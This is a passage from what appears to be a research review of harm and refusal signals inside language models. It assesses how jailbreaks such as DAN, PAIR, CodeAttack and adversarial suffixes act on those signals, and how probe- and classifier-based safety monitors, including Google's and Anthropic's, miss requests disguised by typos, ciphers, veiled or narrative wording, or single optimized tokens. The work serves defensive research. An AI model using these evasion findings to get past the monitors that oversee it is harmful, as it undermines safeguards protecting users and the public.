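The concept names are less certain than the steering effect. Scherbakov and colleagues chose the 1,036 concepts for their relevance to AI safety and alignment, so the concepts with the largest shifts were likely to have alarming names whatever the suffix did. When they checked the directions against real conversations and web pages, behaviours related to attacks on safety were among those with the fewest confirmed examples. They also warn that a high reading for one concept can come from a neighbouring or correlated concept.

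### Direct measurements of the harm signal

The obvious test is to measure the harm signal near the end of the prompt during an attack. Arditi and colleagues mention that *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) found that adversarial suffixes did not much alter the representation of harm, whereas in their own work suffixes heavily suppressed the refusal direction. These findings conflict only if both directions represent the same thing. If harm and refusal are separate, as Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments suggest, both findings can hold because the suffix leaves the harm signal largely in place but stops it from producing a refusal.

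*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports the opposite for various kinds of jailbreak, with evidence that effective ones noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model. The kind of jailbreak may explain the difference. *HARC* (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals while models processed three well-known attacks. DAN, which wraps a request in a role-play, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request, drove the harm signal below zero while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

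In these three cases, the harm signal persisted when the attack added text around the request and fell when the attack changed the request itself. The mixed view would predict this, since rewriting changes the wording the harm signal partly depends on. It also agrees with Zou and colleagues' result, because a suffix only adds text. But three attacks are too few to establish a rule, and none of them is an optimized suffix. PAIR's rewriting may also make some requests milder, in which case a lower harm signal would be partly correct.

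A harm signal that is low in the prompt can also rise during the reply. In *HARC*, both signals returned strongly during replies to DAN and PAIR, and were moderate during replies to CodeAttack. By then the model is processing its own harmful text, which gives it new evidence of harm that doesn't depend on how the request was worded. Yin and colleagues also found heads that keep signalling harm under attack. Together, these results make complete erasure an unlikely explanation for most jailbreaks of chat models. For suffixes in particular, the evidence suggests that the harm signal is present at the request but has too little influence on the tokens where refusal forms.

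That conclusion applies to refusal in chat models, which the work on attention hijacking, attention sinks, prefill attacks and concept shifts studied. The evidence on separate classifiers comes from the four BERT-type classifiers, where suffixes act through early neurons, and from the toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2, where the attacks swapped words. Guards such as WildGuard and LlamaGuard3 are trained as classifiers but have the one-directional attention of a chat model, so a suffix cannot change their activations at the request's own tokens. It is not yet known whether a suffix defeats these guards by taking attention away from the request or by activating learned shortcuts.

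## Whether a successful probe shows that a model reads harm

Most of the evidence that a harm signal survives an attack comes from probes, or probe-like directions, that researchers fitted to labelled prompts. Even a very accurate probe can be poor evidence that the model reads harm. The probe may have learned a cue that correlated with harm in its training data, or it may have found real information about harm that the model doesn't use when it replies.

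### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. They used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two collections.

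The researchers then took probes trained on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one harmful collection, and tested them on collections they had not seen. Dolly is harmless, while HarmBench and AdvBench are harmful. The table shows the share of each that the probes flagged.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
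| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

One Gemma probe flagged a tenth of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of HarmBench. A threshold set too high wouldn't explain this by itself, because the probe would still flag harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The cause may be grammar, since Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe could separate the training prompts by telling questions from instructions, and it would then fail to flag AdvBench prompts.

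Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short runs of words. The simplest version computes

score = log [ P(harmful) / P(harmless) ] + Σ over words w of n_w × log [ P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless) ]

where n_w is the number of times w occurs in the prompt. A word that is four times as common in the harmful training prompts adds log 4 each time it appears, and word order makes no difference. On familiar collections these classifiers had accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A near-perfect score on such data therefore requires no grasp of harm. It doesn't follow that the probes count words, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

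### Harmless prompts in a harmful format

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts correctly.

A probe was "right" here if it labeled a cleaned prompt harmless, so the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. The paper is easy to misread on this point because Wang and colleagues describe the same figures both as a collapse in accuracy and as high accuracy on cleaned prompts. If the correct label were "malicious", an accuracy of 8% would mean that the probes labeled 92% of the cleaned prompts harmless, which would contradict the paper's conclusion.

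They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts so that their format no longer matched that of the harmful collections. The results below are for probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Collection | Accuracy before cleaning | Cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
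| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The content was harmless both times, so the change in format must explain the drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns. The high flag rates before paraphrasing are good evidence for that. However, the cleaning instructions called for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and a model may process some of these as misspelled harmful requests.

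The low rates after paraphrasing are weaker evidence that the probes recognized harmless content. The same kind of probe also classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so it may classify almost anything unfamiliar that way. Running the probes on the original harmful prompts, paraphrased in the same way, would test this.

Individual words mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain violent or otherwise alarming words.

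Neither the layer nor the type of classifier made much difference. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, still had 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar prompts, and they detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts when they had not been trained on that dataset. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned prompts much as the original classifier did.

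### The training data or the representation

In these experiments, all the examples with a given label came from a single collection, so a probe could use format to predict the label, and nothing in training discouraged this. The results on cleaned prompts show what these probes learned, but a probe trained on other data might detect harm from the same activations. The results are therefore strong evidence that the training data was flawed, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent harm.

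Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three models correctly classified at least 96.5% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. But classifiers based on word counts also do well on such prompts, so this is a weak test of understanding. The models' answers about the cleaned prompts would be more informative.

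Results from other probes suggest that the training data matter a great deal. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Llorente-Saguer's directions ranked nearly all of them below harmful ones.

A more direct test is to train a probe on harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with all of XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group it had not trained on. The probes read base models, which have no chat training. The last two columns come from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers that no probe had trained on.

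| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe clearly beat the text-only classifier, which counts short sequences of characters, so the activations must contain something about these prompts that such counts miss. On OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but roughly a third of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm. Some of those apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the labels, which come from OR-Bench's automatic moderation.

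The thresholds didn't carry over either. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

XSTest has only 450 prompts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built much larger sets of matched pairs, with up to a million examples each. In the set for general harm, a request about printing passable banknotes at home is paired with a harmless one about stage money. Claude wrote both versions. When a word kept appearing on only one side, later pairs included it on the other, so that no single word would reveal the label.

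Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that it depends on the size of the model and the number of labelled examples:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D × √N), with floor = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions and D is the number of examples. For a probe that reads all layers of Qwen2.5 to judge whether a statement is true, they found A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. These values give a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters an error of 0.49 with 32 examples, which is almost the same as guessing, 0.14 with 10,000, and about 0.10 with unlimited examples. But on some public safety datasets, a probe on a model of that size was close to perfect after 32 examples. Wu and Wei report that the labels in many public datasets can be predicted from the words alone.

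The floor also fell with model size for general harm and for harmful requests inside jailbreaks, with different constants. If the probes relied on single words, size should matter little, because small models represent words well too. The improvement suggests that the probes use something that larger models compute better. That could be harm, or knowledge of which combinations of words tend to be dangerous.

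### Leaving out whole datasets

Another remedy is to train on many datasets at once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text, with 105,000 prompts in total. With the usual random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested each dataset with a probe trained on the other 17, the overall AUROC was 0.912. In three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

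These probes still did better than those trained on a single pair of collections. When trained on the other datasets, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, compared with at most 41.7% and 29.0% for Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model. The comparison is rough because the layer was the same but other settings differed. It suggests that varied training data lead a probe to use features that carry over to new datasets.

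Fomin looked for features that don't. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature j, the retention score compares its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after dataset i is left out:

r_j = min over datasets i of [ w_j without i / w_j with all ]

If a feature's weight is 0.50 with all datasets and drops to 0.10 when one email collection is left out, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

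Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A second experiment removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, although it should have helped if dataset identity and harm were separate. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect of removing the dataset directions varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. In this representation, information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about its harm.

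### Typing errors

Typing errors change a prompt much less than switching datasets does, which changes style, subject and kind of harm all at once. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three small errors to each prompt, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. A language model judged that models still understood the original and altered prompts as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, a figure that includes pairs with much heavier errors.

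The probe read Llama 3.1 8B's last layer at the end of the user's message. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. Most harmful prompts still ranked above most harmless ones, but many scored below a strict threshold.

The loss came mainly from the position at which the probe read the activation. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, more than the average 34.6 degrees between two different prompts at the end of the message. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, retrained the probe to read at the end of that text, and got 98.7% recall on the prompts with errors. A small neural network reading at the original position lost as much as the linear probe. Probes that combined all the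 tokens lost at most half a point, although the better ones still lost nearly four points when every second word had an error.

The harm signal was evidently still available after a typo, but the probe was reading it from a poor location, so the result is weak evidence that probes detect only wording. The same study found a larger problem with unfamiliar data. Holding out whole datasets lowered the AUROC of five probe designs from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without added errors. All the probe tests used a single model.

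Some small disturbances rarely change a probe's verdict. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that when the probe read the prompt, rounding differences from changing the batch size or numerical precision altered fewer than one verdict in a thousand.

### What control tasks rule out

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it can succeed by learning something on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. A researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "lamp" might always count as a verb, relabels the text accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on it. The language model has no reason to represent random labels, so success on this control task should come from the probe. The measure is

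selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored about 94% on the real labels and 74% on the random ones, a selectivity of about 20 points. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The random labels may be easier to recover than they look, because activations usually identify the word and the probe then needs only to memorize its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that the best strategy on a control task is pure memorization.

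Control tasks don't address the main worry about harm probes, which is that they may detect a surface cue that correlates with harm. Llorente-Saguer found that a final full stop almost perfectly separated AdvBench from Alpaca. A probe that detected only the full stop would score near 100% on the real labels and about 50% on labels assigned at random to prompts. Its selectivity, the gap between those scores, would be high even though it didn't detect harm. Matched prompts and text-only classifiers are better checks for such cues.

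Directions computed from two averages have little capacity to memorize, so they need different controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses directions computed from shuffled labels and directions drawn at random. The two controls gave similar average results but different spreads, so the choice of control can affect whether a result looks unusual.

### Information that is present but unused

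Even a probe that measures harm perfectly would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose one activation encodes how harmful a prompt is, another controls refusal, and both are high for ordinary harmful prompts. A probe on the first activation would predict refusals perfectly, but if no later part of the model uses that activation, changing it would not affect the reply.

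A probe's direction may not be the one the model uses, since many directions can classify about equally well. Tsatsos took probes from base models and applied them unchanged to later models trained from those models. The direction between the average safe and average unsafe prompt had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the later models, but the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

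To test whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found, researchers intervene on the model's activations. Steering shows that adding more of the direction is enough to change the output, but adding a lot can create activations that no real text would produce.

Removing a direction tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. With h the activation and d a direction of length 1, the operation is

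new h = h − (h · d) × d

If removing d changes the output, something along d mattered. If it doesn't, the model may not use d, or other components may have compensated. Removing d also affects everything mixed into it. Suppose the first coordinate measures harm and the second bluntness, with h = (5, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · d is 3, and subtracting 3d from h gives a new activation of (3.2, −2.4). Much of the harm remains, and the bluntness has changed from 0 to −2.4.

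Researchers use random directions as a control to check whether any similar intervention would have had as large an effect. This control is weaker for removal than for steering, where the researcher can push equally far along the probe's direction and the random one. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation vector's length, so removing it changes almost nothing.

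### Refusal and persona

Zhong and Li (2026) used all three methods in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by telling a model to be compliant in some runs and the opposite in others, then added it at layer 20 while the model processed 313 harmful prompts. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
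|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasize the recovery at layer 20, but removing a direction at the layer where it was just added mostly undoes the addition. The recovery at layer 22 is better evidence, because two layers had already processed the altered activations. Removal at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the persona is added two layers later. The random control has the weakness described above. Removing the direction for an unrelated trait, such as patience, would be a stricter test.

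Models that stopped refusing didn't always give harmful help. With the added persona, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent or only partly revealing, and 42% were real compliance.

The refusal direction was a clearer case of a signal being present without its usual effect. Zhong and Li had chosen layer 14 because adding the direction there makes a model refuse harmless requests. When the persona was also present, adding it at that layer left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. Something in the late layers can therefore stop an earlier refusal signal from producing a refusal, so a probe placed before those layers could detect a strong refusal signal even when the model complied.

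Unsurprisingly, a direction for compliance reduces refusals, but direct cancellation of the refusal direction explains at most a small part of the effect. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean they were exact opposites.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to control refusal. Zhong and Li cite a later paper, by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), which found that refusal occupies several dimensions. The two findings are compatible. If two independent directions can each cause a refusal, a search for the best single direction will find one that works for steering. A probe on that direction would still miss refusals that arise along the other.

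Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They chose the layer where one direction best separated safe from unsafe prompts, then trained a linear classifier at that layer. Its F1 score was above 0.90 for finance, law and regulation, in the mid-0.70s for social media, and no higher for subtle hate speech. But they computed a new direction for each subject area and each language because they think "safe" and "unsafe" are not fixed universal categories, so their results are evidence for one direction per setting. Testing the finance direction on hate speech would show whether the settings share one.

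Attacks seem to vary as well. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, accuracy was at least 70% in five models and above 80% in three. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Probes transferred better only in Ministral, which had no safety training.

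Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. A simpler possibility is that their probes predict success by recognizing the attack method. This could work in Gemma 7B, where the typical method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 35%. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all attacks shared one mechanism. The steering experiments are some evidence against this explanation, since using the probes to shift activations made models comply more or less often, as intended. Comparing successful and failed attempts within a single method would be a cleaner test.

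If refusal and jailbreaks do involve several features, one direction's reading can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes.

### Safety features that other features hold down

Looking only at active features can also miss a feature that would be active if others didn't suppress it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied this in five models using transcoders, which describe each MLP block as a large set of features. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt. Most are unrelated to the prompt, but some would respond to it if other features didn't suppress them. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2 might receive 5 units of input from a harmful request and −4 from features that respond to a fictional frame. The total of 1 is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive, just like one that received no input.

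Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidate safety features in each model and switched them off one at a time on harmful prompts that the model had refused. For 78% to 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into compliance, which is a weak test because a single changed response is enough to pass. Switching off the strongest feature turned 82.5% of the refusals into compliance. When another language model rewrote refused requests until they succeeded, several of these features were suppressed two to four times as much, and their activation fell by up to 80%.

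Rewriting a prompt changes its wording, so Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppression directly, leaving the prompt unchanged. At the highest strength, 29% of refusals became compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random active features by the same factor. Suppression can therefore weaken refusal without a change in the text. But restoring a single feature or weakening its suppressors rarely brought a refusal back, and they infer that refusal depends on several such features together.

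They also report that a probe combining input, suppression and importance for refusal separated harmful from harmless prompts better than active features did, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.668 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.719 against 0.421 in Qwen3-8B. The active-feature baselines are suspiciously weak, since 0.421 is worse than chance and Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector did well with the same model on prompts from the same collection. The blind spot is also narrower for probes that read the residual stream. A suppressed feature adds nothing to the stream, but the stream may still contain the information that would have activated it, which a probe could detect.

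## How far monitors built on these features can be relied on

A monitor that relies partly on wording can do well on a standard test and much worse in use, because people phrase requests in ways the test didn't cover. For an operator, the size of that drop matters more than which explanation of the features is right. Several groups have measured this drop by changing the input while keeping most or all of its meaning.

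### Simple changes to the input

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) reports a test of 15 models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Thirteen were guard models, most of them from Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma series. The other two were the same Mistral model given different instructions. The test used 100 blatantly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones as controls. The researchers misspelled the keywords in both sets, disguised them (for example by removing the vowels) or put the whole prompt into a cipher. They also rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand in veiled language.

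The table compares the most downloaded guard, LlamaGuard3 8B, with the smaller Granite Guardian 3.

| Change | LlamaGuard3, unsafe missed | LlamaGuard3, safe flagged | Granite, unsafe missed | Granite, safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Mixed typing errors | 8% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Vowels removed from keywords | 22% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| One of the ciphers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
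| Veiled language | 32% | – | 3% | – |

Granite flags altered text largely regardless of content, so it looks almost immune to these changes when tested only on unsafe prompts. Neither guard distinguished safe from unsafe prompts in the cipher, since one labelled them all safe and the other labelled them all unsafe. Flagging all encoded text may be a sensible policy because few people encode a harmless question, but flagging text with typing errors would catch many harmless questions.

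Granite's developers had included adversarial attacks in its training data, which may explain this. Karne found that a guard learns to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm when such wording appears only in harmful examples, and a guard could learn to treat odd spelling the same way. Granite had evidently also learned something close to the wording of one attack template in the test, which places a request inside nested fictional scenes. It caught every unsafe prompt in the published version of the template but also flagged every safe one. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template in five ways and kept its logic, between 55% and 98% of the unsafe prompts got past Granite, depending on the version.

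Veiled language raised the average miss rate of the 15 models from 7% to 30%, which fits Karne's results for indirect requests. In this study, people rewrote the prompts by hand because automatic rewriting often changes what a prompt asks for.

In the best-known result on adversarial suffixes, Bassani and Sanchez misled safety classifiers 44.5% of the time on average by adding a single token. The rate ranged from 8% for one Granite model to 97% for Llama Guard 2. The average includes prompts that the classifiers missed even without the token, so the token accounts for roughly 37 percentage points. Bassani and Sanchez searched for the tokens with GCG and do not show that any one token works on every prompt, so these may not be universal triggers. A comparison with random tokens would have shown how much of the effect depended on the search.

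GCG uses the guard's weights, which are public for these models but not for a company's private monitor. An attacker who gets past the guard also still needs the chat model to answer. However, the unsafe prompts were unusually obvious, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that guards may do worse on subtler ones, so good results in this test are weaker evidence than bad ones.

### Stability under paraphrase

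Paraphrases can change a guard's verdict even when they aren't meant to fool it. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing changed at least a third of six guards' confident "unsafe" verdicts. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 24% to 83% of replies with safety scores between 0.25 and 0.75, but these changes are less worrying because a small shift in such a score can cross the 0.5 threshold.

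Pinneri and Louizos used a model to judge whether paraphrases kept their meaning, and tested it on other sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs the model accepted met the researchers' standard for "very similar". Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but the model then found under 7% of the pairs that qualified. Deliberate paraphrases are probably equivalent more often than the pairs in that test, so the real error rate is likely lower than 36%, but these errors could still account for many of the label changes.

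Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy. After consistency training, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest average rate of label changes among the six guards (6.5%), but it classified only 49% of replies correctly on a separate test. The larger Granite had a label-change rate of 9.1% and an accuracy of 83%.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a positive constant to make a guard's confidence more realistic. This cannot move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so every text keeps the label it had before. Pinneri and Louizos report another apparent improvement from scaling in ShieldGemma, where the rate of label changes among replies with middling scores dropped from 50% to 3%. The rate can drop only because different replies now fall into the middle group. Label changes over all replies are therefore a better basis for comparing guards than label changes within bands of confidence.

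### Google's probes

Google has published results from a much larger test, although it covers only requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on prompt activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test sets differed from the training data in length, number of turns and style. The table compares a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe the researchers chose for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. Google's deployed probes may differ from those tested.

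| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| About security, short | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| About security, several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attack requests missed* | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
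| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts because the harmless text outweighed them. If 20 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost −1. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 10 in this example. The averaging probe's misses are a failure of its design and have nothing to do with whether Gemini represents harm.

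The last two rows are more relevant to wording. The researchers made the jailbreak prompts by applying known methods to the short attack requests, yet the selected probe missed fewer of the jailbreak prompts than of the original requests. The probe may be responding partly to the style of jailbreaks, which could be tested by applying the same methods to harmless requests. For the narrative prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro made each attack request a natural part of a story. The probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, about five times its rate for short requests. Kramár and colleagues used another model to check that the replies were still harmful, so milder requests probably don't explain most of the difference.

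Each probe's threshold is chosen to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a missed attack. These weights partly explain why the selected probe flags under 1% of ordinary short prompts but 7% to 11% of harmless prompts about security.

The probe adds little cost, so an operator can run it on every prompt and use a language model only for uncertain cases. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash for all of them, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

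### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's system is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that takes activations from all layers of the chat model and scores the exchange while the model is still writing. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

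final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single token with an unusually high score couldn't flag the whole exchange. This should weaken shortcuts that depend on one alarming word, but it would do less against a cue spread over a whole passage, such as a blunt tone.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower. If nearly all traffic is harmless, it can't be much above 0.05%, or 500 false alarms per million exchanges. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as running a classifier of the same general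 kind on every exchange.

People tested the monitor by trying to break it, which is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and none that drew answers to all eight with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 attacks of the first kind in 695,000 attempts, or about four per 198,000. The lower rate is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

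Cunningham and colleagues do not report how the probe's verdict changes when the same request is worded more softly. They do say that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which would be expected if the probe responds partly to topic.

Most of the direct evidence for shortcuts comes from much smaller systems. Bassani and Sanchez mainly tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the guards in the experiments on refusal phrases and paraphrases had at most 9 billion. None of these tests included Google's or Anthropic's production monitors. The figures for single tokens, inserted refusals and paraphrases therefore haven't been shown to hold for those monitors or for the strongest current systems, which are newer than the models in both companies' papers. But larger systems can also depend on wording. Karne found some dependence in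 a guard with 120 billion parameters, and the results with narrative prompts suggest that Google's probes have it too.

### Why monitors fail together

How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. If two monitors each miss a share m of harmful requests and their misses have correlation r, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss a fraction m of harmful requests, and their misses have correlation r, then both miss a fraction m² + r × m(1 − m). The first term is the fraction both would miss if their misses were independent, and the second follows from the definition of correlation for yes/no outcomes. With m = 0.3, both monitors miss 9% of harmful requests if r is 0, and 9% + 0.6 × 21% = 21.6% if r is 0.6. The second monitor still helps in that case, because one monitor alone would miss 30%, but more than twice as many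 requests get through as an operator who assumed independence would expect.

A shared dependence on wording is enough to correlate monitors' misses. Suppose half of all harmful requests are softly worded and the rest are blunt, and each of two monitors misses 55% of the soft requests and 5% of the blunt ones. Each then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, the two monitors miss the same request in 0.55² = 30.25% of soft cases and 0.05² = 0.25% of blunt ones. The average is 15.25%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent overall, so r is about 0.3. The same arithmetic applies to anything that makes some requests harder for every monitor, so correlated misses don't prove that monitors share a shortcut.

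Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that check AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same ones. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their misses had been independent. The formula gives an r of about 0.43. A set of 174 hand-written text patterns missed 13.4%, but the patterns and one of the judges both missed the same 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates.

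Combining different kinds of monitor worked better than combining two of the same kind. But the developers had tuned the patterns on most of this data, and the patterns missed 53% on the rest. Difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how Yang measures difficulty. The remainder could come from shared features or from difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

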